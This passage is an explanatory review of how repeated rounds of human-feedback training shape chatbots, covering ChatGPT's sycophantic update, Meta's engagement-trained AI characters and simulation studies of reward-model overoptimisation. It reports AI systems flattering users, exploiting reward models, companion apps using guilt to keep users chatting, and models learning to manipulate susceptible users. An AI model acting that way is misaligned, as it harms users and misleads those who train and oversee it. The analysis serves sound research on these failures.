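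An annotator also has no stake in the business plan, whereas the user who wrote it may be hoping for praise and will usually rate the response long before finding out whether the advice was sound. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Thumbs-down ratings may be more trustworthy, since OpenAI says they usually mean something went wrong.

Lambert suggested in Interconnects that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, especially if that person is the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how much each answer in three public datasets validated the user's claims. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

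| | Anthropic's 2022 annotators | Chatbot Arena's users | Community Alignment's annotators, in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5% | +7.8% | +1.0% |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9% | +16.3% | +1.8% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the lean towards agreement occurred where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt that human preferences reward flattery in general. Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's users do, and leaned slightly more towards agreement overall than those users did. But only the Chatbot Arena users leaned further towards agreement when the stakes were high. This fits the idea that a personal stake matters, but the datasets also differ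 in their prompts, models and instructions. The figures in the last row are also uncertain, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues state only that each comes from more than 100 pairs, and with 100 the margin of error would be around 14 points.

Chatbot Arena's users also chose between two answers, so these figures don't show how biased thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is. Meta has measured biases in models trained on its own users' signals.

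### Finding the users who pay attention

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side and asks which is better. This restores the comparison between answers, but the user may click without reading them. Hidden test questions can't catch this because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025) proposed estimating each user's attentiveness from their choices alone in *Users as Annotators*.

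Their method takes one answer from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. Attentive users should pick A more often than careless ones do. The chance that a user picks A is

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the chance that a fully attentive user prefers A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will pick A in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an η of 0.2 in about 27.

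The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. It works out which values of η best fit each user's choices, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. Choices alone can't separate η from μ, because a fully attentive user with a μ of 0.6 picks A as often as a user with an η of 0.2 and a μ of 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ, which they assume is the same for all users.

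Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. The attentive choices came from a Skywork reward model, and the rest were random. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, either on everyone's choices or only on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four tests with different prompts and mixes of users, filtering raised the win rate against the original model by one to six points, for example from 63% to 67%.

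Filtering helps only when the two answering models differ in quality. With a μ of 0.74, it raised the win rate from 60% to 64%, compared with 67% when the researchers filtered by the users' true attentiveness. When both answers came from the same model, filtering did not help, because attentive and careless users pick each answer equally often. A company would therefore have to show users some answers from a weaker model to learn whose judgement to trust.

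The simulation includes careless users but none who read carefully and prefer to be flattered. If OpenAI had used HH as the stronger model because its A/B test favoured HH, the method would have rated users who liked flattery as attentive and discarded those who consistently disliked it as careless. Having experts estimate μ could prevent this only if they recognised the flattery and preferred the other model. The method would then keep the users who agreed with the experts, much as OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT selected annotators who agreed with its researchers.

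### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback, to let more users test models before release and to offer a choice of personalities. The second post dealt with launches. OpenAI said it would:

- treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
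- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to expert testers;
- sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" test before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but gives no details. OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness, and HH had done well on the same kind of measure.

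OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. This drop may partly reflect training on a similar score. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These results are more convincing because they come from real conversations, although OpenAI called them preliminary.

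Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation set for emotional reliance, a subject that in May was still a research project outside the launch process.

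Reward signals continued to have side effects that OpenAI noticed late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. When researchers compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, this signal scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy setting. This is much firmer evidence of a cause than OpenAI gave for the sycophancy. OpenAI could have tested the thumbs signal the same way, by comparing how it scored flattering and frank answers.

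OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a new launch check. The check takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then count various kinds of bad behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the check on releases in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The check correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests with deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. The check can still be badly wrong about how common a problem will be, and in the worst case for GPT-5.4 its estimate was 21 times too low.

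A sycophancy grader could be used the same way, and its result wouldn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answers. But the simulation produces only one new answer per conversation, so it can't show how a user's relationship with the model changes over weeks, which OpenAI said it had neglected in April 2025.

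## Meta's social chat models over fifteen versions, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI treated people's return to ChatGPT as one sign that it was useful, while Meta made people's use of the product the goal when it trained the model behind its AI characters. Users create these characters, share them and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta's researchers published in March 2026, follows the model through 15 versions. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight about four weeks apart between August 2024 and March 2025.

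The comparisons also served a different purpose from those in InstructGPT and Llama 2, which used annotators' preferences to judge how good an answer was. For the social chat models, Meta's annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were. The reward model trained on these rankings was a substitute for how often and how much people chat, which training can't use directly.

### From one version to the next

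A user's conversations with a character they created can help train the next version of Meta's model. Meta first drops conversations that fail its privacy and safety checks and removes some of those that are very similar to one another. It then adjusts the sample so that no character accounts for more than 3% of it and at least 10% consists of opening exchanges.

An annotator reads the keeper's description, the conversation so far and two possible answers, and picks the more engaging one. Meta calls this static annotation. In interactive annotation, the annotator talks to the keeper and judges the answers at every turn, as Anthropic's annotators had done. Annotators also report needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a poor answer. In a separate task, they mildly provoke the character to see whether it stays in role. Meta filters out pairs whose answers differ too much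 in length or number of emojis, because the reward model might otherwise learn to rely on those differences.

Meta trains two kinds of reward model on the comparisons. The pointwise model gives each answer its own score, like the reward models in the earlier projects. The pairwise model takes both answers as input and predicts which one is better. It can't score a single answer, so Meta uses the pointwise model to train the policy and both models to evaluate it. If the policy has learned to exploit one model, the other may still rate its answers poorly.

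The policy starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For rejection sampling, Meta uses the candidate model that best suits each recent prompt and keeps the winning answer only if its score passes a threshold. Some candidates have 405 billion parameters, although Meta deploys only the 70-billion-parameter size. Meta then runs SFT on these answers, mixed with safety data and Llama 3.1's own training examples. DPO, the main preference stage in Llama 3's recipe, is used here only for small fixes to urgent safety and style problems.

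Reinforcement learning then produces most of the gain in engagement. Meta first used online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to new answers from the policy. It later switched to a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores several answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. GRPO did slightly better in an A/B test. Both methods keep the earlier conversation fixed and train the policy only on its next answer.

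Before release, Meta runs standard benchmarks, measures how often the reward models prefer the new version to the old one, and counts faults such as needless refusals. Finally, it gives the new version to about 10% of users for seven days and compares them with another 10% who keep the current one. It reports two results:

- Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters.
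- Engagement depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, averaged over users who engaged at all.

Someone who chats on two of the seven days and sends 30 messages counts as 2/7 in the first average and 30 in the second. Depth leaves out people who never chatted, so it can fall just because a better model attracts extra users who send only a few messages.

### A reward model that is out of date within a month

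*CharacterFlywheel* measures how quickly a reward model goes out of date, which the Llama 2 paper does not. Between September and December 2024, the researchers trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected by the time it was trained, and tested every model on every batch. The table gives accuracy on static comparisons first, then on interactive ones.

| Reward model's latest batch | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
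|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

Each model does little better than chance on a batch it has not trained on, especially on interactive comparisons. The November model chose correctly on 61.9% of December's static comparisons and 54.6% of its interactive ones. Retraining with the December batch raised these figures to 74.2% and 66.9%. Accuracy on the older batches hardly changed, and any drop was less than one percentage point.

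The researchers credit their annotation guidelines, which they deliberately kept stable so that later comparisons would not contradict earlier ones. That explanation is reasonable, but they had no batch collected under different guidelines for comparison. They also trained each new reward model on all the old batches, which by itself would help it keep what it had learned. The guidelines did not stay entirely fixed either, since the questions put to annotators changed over time and Meta adjusted the guidelines after version 12 used too many emojis.

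The reason for the low accuracy on new batches is less clear. If the September model had learned what makes a conversation engaging, it should have done better than chance on November's interactive comparisons. People's preferences may depend heavily on what the current policy gets wrong. Or the reward models may have learned features peculiar to each batch. For example, if one model in the pool wrote most of the chosen answers that month, a reward model could score well by recognising its style. Some of the jump in accuracy after retraining would then not help the next version. Testing the reward models on new comparisons from the same weeks, but between models missing from the training data, would help separate the two explanations.

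A reward model with low accuracy on the next batch may still have trained the policy well. The October reward model's accuracy was close to chance on November's interactive comparisons, but version 11, which came out a week after the October batch and had presumably trained against that model, raised engagement depth by 18.2%. Training may remove the differences a reward model can detect, because once most of the policy's answers have the qualities the reward model favours, annotators are choosing between answers that differ in other ways.

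### One annotator or three

NVIDIA had paid at least three annotators to judge each pair. To find out whether collecting several judgements per pair was worthwhile for engagement, Meta's researchers had three annotators judge each pair in a set drawn from user traffic. They made three training sets from the judgements: one with only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, one with every judgement including contradictory ones, and one with a single randomly chosen judgement per pair. They then tested the resulting reward models on single judgements and on unanimous pairs.

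| Training data | Pointwise model, single judgements | Pointwise model, unanimous pairs | Pairwise model, single judgements | Pairwise model, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

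Single judgements were about as good for training as unanimous ones. But the improvement from training was clear only on unanimous test pairs, where it was 3.8 to 5.8 points. On test pairs with single judgements, the pointwise model trained on unanimous pairs appeared not to have improved at all.

To see why, suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each annotator independently picks it 70% of the time. Suppose also that training raises the share of pairs in which a reward model picks the better answer from 72% to 77%. Measured against single judgements, the model's accuracy rises only from 58.8% to 60.8%, because it is marked wrong whenever it picks the better answer and the annotator doesn't. When three annotators agree, they are right about 93% of the time, and measured accuracy rises from 68.8% to 73.1%. These figures are close to Meta's.

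The experiment probably understates the advantage of single judgements, because all three training sets came from the same pairs. For the price of three judgements on one pair, a developer could buy one judgement on each of three pairs. The extra annotators are more useful for the test set, which can be much smaller. But a unanimous test set leaves out pairs on which people's tastes differ, so a reward model could get worse at these without anyone noticing. The researchers caution that questions of fact may need stricter agreement than engagement does.

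### What each version added

*CharacterFlywheel* reports how often annotators preferred each early version to the one before it, a figure that Meta's Llama papers had left out. From version 2 to version 7, the win rate stayed between 50.2% and 52.5%. Each gain was small, but the gains seem to add up. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across versions, the gains after version 2 imply that version 7 would beat version 2 about 56% of the time, and that the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o would have risen from 38.5% to 44.7%. When annotators compared version 7 with GPT-4o directly, its win rate was 46.2%.

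Chaining the reward model's win rates over the same steps gives a very different result, in which version 7 beats version 2 about 80% of the time. Anthropic's reward model had also overestimated its policies' progress. Annotators' random choices pull win rates towards 50%, whereas a reward model always picks the answer it scores higher, so part of the gap has a harmless cause.

After the launch, the A/B tests replaced annotators' judgments as the final evaluation of new versions. In the next table, the reward model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the pointwise model scored the new version's answer higher than the previous version's. User traffic comes from the public, and internal traffic comes from people Meta asked to test the characters.

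| Version | Released | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model win rate, user traffic | Reward model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 August | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 11 September | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 30 September | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 25 October | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 25 November | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
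| 13 | 5 January | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 14 February | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 25 March | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The paper's summary counts seven successes out of eight, but only six versions improved on both measures, and only four (10, 11, 13 and 14) did so by more than the margin of error. Some of the improvement also came from sources other than comparisons. The researchers attribute version 9's entire 1.7% rise in breadth to image generation, which that version introduced.

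If the gains measured in one week last, the eight results multiplied together would make depth 74% higher and breadth 21% higher than before version 8. Some of the gains may come from curiosity about a character that has begun to talk differently, and no published test compares version 15 directly with version 8. Even so, these are the most direct results any developer has published on how successive rounds affected a product in use.

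The characters also became better at staying in role. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15 according to the appendix, but from over 20% to under 5% according to the main text. The summary also cites a rise from 59.2% to 84.8% on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, but the Llama model Meta started from already scored 87.5%. Version 7 scored well below that model in mathematics (50.5% against 68.0% on the MATH benchmark) and in one of two programming tests (66.6% against 86.0%). Meta accepted such losses because few people ask these characters for help with such tasks.

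### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's answers above version 11's 70.7% of the time, which made it look like the best update so far. On internal traffic, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The researchers concluded that training had overoptimised the policy, pushing it into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable. From then on, they treated a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal.

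One failure, version 12, is weak evidence for a 65% ceiling, and the results of the other seven versions count against it. Versions 11 and 14 had the largest gains in breadth, with win rates on user traffic of 66.5% and 68.1%, so a strict ceiling would have held back the two best releases by that measure. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the new limits, but version 14 did so only when its win rate was measured with the pairwise model (64.0%). Apart from version 12, versions with higher win rates on user traffic almost always had larger gains in breadth. Elsewhere the researchers mention keeping win rates below 70%. That limit is consistent with the results of all eight versions, but version 14 succeeded with a win rate only 2.6 points below version 12's.

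The gap between the two win rates is a more convincing warning sign, at 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. The gap is also a plausible sign because a real improvement should show up in both kinds of conversation, whereas a policy that exploits errors in the reward model may do so only on prompts like those it trained on. Anthropic's check with two reward models had relied on similar reasoning. But the evidence for a particular threshold is again a single case. Meta could have learned more by training several policies to different win rates from the same starting point and testing them all on users, much as OpenAI had done with annotators for its summarisation policies in 2020.

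### Recent prompts and difficult ones

To test how fresh the data should be, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions'. Users who got the first policy had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth.

Both policies wrote new answers during training, so they differed in the conversations they continued. An old conversation contains the old version's messages, with its habits and mistakes, so a policy trained on it practises replying in situations that it no longer creates. The result supports refreshing the prompts, which is easy for a developer once a product has users. It doesn't show how much new human comparisons help. It also comes from a single test, and the paper gives no margin of error.

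Meta also wanted prompts that were difficult for the policy. Choosing those with the lowest average reward was misleading, because long conversations tended to score lower whatever the quality of the answer, and role-play and romantic prompts ended up four times over-represented. The researchers instead sampled several answers to each prompt and chose the prompts on which scores varied most, since the policy can learn more when some answers are much better than others. A fixed minimum score in rejection sampling may have a similar problem, since it would exclude good answers in long conversations.

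Sometimes the researchers collected a new round of data to fix a fault in the reward model. For example, users who wrote in Hindi often got answers in English, and the researchers found that the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. They collected extra comparisons to correct this and added SFT and DPO examples from the failed conversations. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

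### Why Meta kept users' reactions out of reinforcement learning

Annotators' comparisons were Meta's main source of reward, but it also trained models to predict what users would do after an answer. The signals included a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the models for replies and thumbs-up mostly agreed with the preference model about which version was better. The researchers nevertheless found four biases that a policy could exploit:

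- Users often ignored a clarifying question and clicked only when the final answer came, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions.
- They tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to reward flattery. The researchers compared this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- The ratio of positive to negative clicks differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and image generation. A model could predict the click from the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
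- A user who was already pleased was more likely to click, so the model gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

The last two biases depend mainly on the conversation, so they should largely cancel out when a model ranks several answers to the same prompt. The first two depend on the answer itself, so they remain. Meta decided to use only the models for replies and thumbs-up, and only as extra scores in rejection sampling, which changes a policy less than reinforcement learning does.

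The researchers also cite the "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason for this decision. They don't say how version 12 used these signals, but the remark suggests that Meta may have trained it on them directly. If so, the problem may have been the kind of reward as well as how hard Meta optimised it, and a ceiling on the win rate would only partly fix it.

Hiding a feature from the reward model may not stop the policy from developing it. In another experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the prompts. Meta now cleans up the prompts as well as the reward model's training data.

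The experiment rules out a direct reward for emojis. But copying explains why a policy uses emojis better than it explains why their use increases during training. Even with emojis excluded from its input, the reward model may have favoured an excited tone, which tends to come with emojis. Training a second policy on prompts without emojis would have tested the researchers' explanation.

### Engagement as a goal

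*CharacterFlywheel* reports on refusals, preachy answers, safety procedures and much else, but not on whether users were glad of the time they had spent. Critics of companion chatbots object more to the goal of increasing engagement than to any flaw in the training. The newsletter After Babel calls Meta's companions "engagement optimization systems" that engineers built to maximise session length. Meta's account largely supports this description, although it measures days of use and amount of use rather than session length. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity.

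Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families on media, criticises features that increase engagement through emotional attachment. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies' Race for Engagement Has a Body Count*, it recommends that nobody under 18 use AI for companionship, and names Meta's chatbots among those to avoid. A contributor to Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* thinks AI companions can be of real value and opposes a general ban, but warns that a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to make its product addictive.

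Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different view in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that people know what is valuable in their lives. When someone values a habit that an observer thinks is bad, he said, "most of the time in my experience, they're right and you're wrong". He added that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, and that AI would probably not replace personal contact. Patel asked how to avoid a future in which technology leaves people "totally reward-hacked". Zuckerberg replied that people have a good sense of what they want and wouldn't like things constantly competing for their attention. The following month, according to Fortune (2025), he said people would want AI that understands them "in the way that their feed algorithms do", a similarity that is part of what worries critics of social media.

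Zuckerberg's argument depends on use being a reliable sign of value, but De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a case in which it isn't, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations with six companion apps, none of them Meta's, and say goodbye after four exchanges. In 37% of cases the app used guilt, curiosity or similar tactics to keep the user. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The tactics also made them more inclined to leave the app for good.

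Meta's paper gives no evidence that its characters cling to users. But characters that did would score higher on its measures, because a user who argues with a clinging character sends more messages and replies within ten minutes. A seven-day test might not detect a user's intention to leave the app. Breadth is a better sign of value than depth because users decide each day whether to come back. However, the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew had also made people more likely to return daily.

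A good average can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. Meta's researchers kept user signals out of reinforcement learning for other reasons, but the decision should also reduce this risk, because annotators judging how engaging an answer is have less at stake than a lonely user.

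Researchers disagree about whether companion chatbots harm their users in practice. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively, but notes that unhappy people may be more likely to seek such company. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites research linking companions to loneliness and emotional dependence, but also a study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 14 people kept using a chatbot after the three-week study ended, compared with 40 who kept playing the word games given to the control group. That is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently habit-forming, but it is weak evidence about the effects of training one for engagement over many rounds.

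Meta has since become more cautious with teenagers. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to block AI characters, and wrote that replacing human interaction was "not our aim". In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. Adults kept their access, and Meta could find out whether a more engaging version is also better for them, because it already assigns users at random to the old or the new model. It would have to keep each group on its assigned model for longer than a week and ask users how they were doing.

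## Controlled experiments on repeated rounds

In the companies' projects, the comparisons, annotators and training methods often changed at the same time, so the results rarely show what caused an improvement. Even Anthropic's equal-data comparison didn't isolate the effect of its weekly updates. In a simulation, a model replaces the annotators, and researchers can run the same rounds many times while changing one feature.

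### A reward model in place of annotators

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies three choices that come up in every round after the first: which comparisons to train the reward model on, whether to keep using earlier reward models, and how to initialise the policy.

The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, it wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. The researchers trained a "proxy" reward model with 70 million parameters on these choices, then trained the policy against the proxy with 6,000 steps of PPO. As in Gao and colleagues' single-round experiments, they treated the gold model's score as the true quality of an answer.

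Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions. Over four rounds and eight repetitions, they scored about 1.3 million answers for each design.

In the first round, the policy overoptimised so badly that the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. With the best design, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together in each round and the policy improved. Most designs gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

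Average scores can hide disagreement about the few highest-scoring answers, which have a large effect on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore put both reward models' scores on the same scale and compared the full distributions. The distributions converged at first, then diverged as the policy moved far from the SFT model, fastest in the first round. This comparison can still miss errors, because two reward models could rank answers differently but produce the same distribution of scores.

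### Pooling comparisons

After collecting 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds, a developer can train the reward model on the newest 1,000, on all 4,000, or on a sample of 250 from each round. To test this choice, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the SFT model every time and used only the newest reward model.

All three options prevented the collapse seen in the first round. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

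The result for the newest comparisons is the clearest evidence that fresh answers help, because the fourth reward model had as many comparisons as the first and the policy started from the same place. The main difference was which policy had written the answers. One explanation, from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that a reward model too simple to be right about every answer is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on, so even unlimited comparisons of the original policy's answers might not lead to the best policy.

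Most of pooling's advantage seems to come from quantity, since it lost much of its lead when the researchers kept only 1,000 comparisons. Quantity probably mattered more here than it would for a large company, because pooling took the total past the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much. Wolf and colleagues had no run with 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's answers, so they can't say how four pooled rounds compare with one large round.

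Old comparisons may also help when policy training restarts from the SFT model, because during training the policy again produces answers like those from earlier rounds, and the reward model has to score them correctly.

### Combining reward models

A developer can keep the old reward models, each trained on its own round, and combine them instead of pooling the comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. If three reward models score an answer 3, 2 and −1, the average is 1.3 and the lowest score is −1. When the lowest score is used, the policy gains from an error only if every model makes it.

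With the 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest reward model alone, and all did worse than pooling the comparisons. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every old reward model on every answer during PPO. Pooling makes each reward model slower to train, but PPO then requires running only one.

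### Restarting the policy or continuing

Anthropic restarted its policy from the same model every week, which discarded the previous week's training. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the last policy and with starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights.

Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, while policies that restarted improved every round with comparisons sampled in the same way. Long training had also made the continuing policies' answers less varied, which left PPO fewer alternatives to learn from. The compromise improved steadily on average but still scored below restarting, and the runs that had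 overoptimised most did not recover under it. It worked better with the larger proxies.

Whether a developer can undo an early mistake therefore depends on whether they restart the policy each round or keep training it. Both approaches keep the earlier comparisons, including those that expose the mistake, but continued training also starts from the weights that produce it.

The setup put continuing from the previous round's policy at a disadvantage. Every round ran for the full 6,000 steps, and the KL coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. The penalty also measured distance from each round's starting policy, so it ignored drift from earlier rounds. A developer who stopped each round near its peak would have less drift to undo.

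*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with DPO. The researchers gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and ran repeated cycles in which the latest model's answers always counted as chosen and the original model's as rejected. When each cycle continued from the last model, the trait often grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted instead, the trait grew in only one setup, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

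This exaggerates what happens in practice, because no annotator would choose the newer model's answer every time. But if annotators slightly favour flattery in every round, a policy that keeps its weights between rounds could become more flattering each time.

### An open recipe for three rounds

Dong and colleagues wrote *RLHF Workflow* because Anthropic and Meta had not fully released the data, models and training details behind their repeated rounds. They released their own data, models and training details, along with the code. They couldn't afford annotators, so they used a reward model trained on public preference datasets to label every comparison.

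One experiment fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used 20,000 new prompts in each of three rounds. The policy generated several answers to each prompt, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. The reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. DPO then trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far.

The researchers had also trained a model that compares two answers directly. It judged reasoning better, with 94.7% accuracy on that part of RewardBench compared with 86.4% for the scoring model. They used the scoring model because ranking eight answers takes eight scores but 28 direct comparisons, and because a length penalty is easy to subtract from a score.

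| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2% | 5.6 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 22.5% | 22.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 31.3% | 29.1 |
| Three rounds, with a length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1 |
| Three rounds, with a different reward model | 20.7% | 24.3 |

Three rounds clearly beat DPO on a fixed dataset, and scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not fall much. However, with a reward model more biased towards long answers, three rounds did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO on the fixed dataset. Dong and colleagues note that repeated rounds amplify the bias towards length. A length penalty shortened answers by 42%, which raised one of two test scores and lowered the other.

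All three rounds used the same reward model, so the experiment added no new human judgements after the start. It is evidence for training a policy on its own answers, but not for retraining the reward model. It also doesn't show how much using several rounds contributed, because the published results don't include a run in which this reward model evaluated the SFT model's answers to all 60,000 prompts in a single round.

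To halve the training time, Dong and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, and they saw no loss of performance. Unlike the two experiments where continuing from the last policy did harm, they kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, so the KL penalty still applied to the policy's total distance from that model. They used a KL coefficient of 0.1 and also trained on the pairs from earlier rounds.

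The choice of reference model may matter as much as the starting point. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary repeated DPO against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. The third-round win rate was 31.6% when the reference was an average of earlier policies, and 38.8% when the weight of each earlier policy was learned. Wolf and colleagues and Roe and colleagues changed the starting point and the reference together, so their experiments can't show which change made the results worse.

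### Updating after every 64 comparisons

Shorter rounds keep the reward model closer to the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules at Google DeepMind, using a policy with 9 billion parameters. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro was used in place of human annotators. It sampled each choice from its predicted probabilities, so an answer with a 70% chance of being preferred was still rejected 30% of the time.

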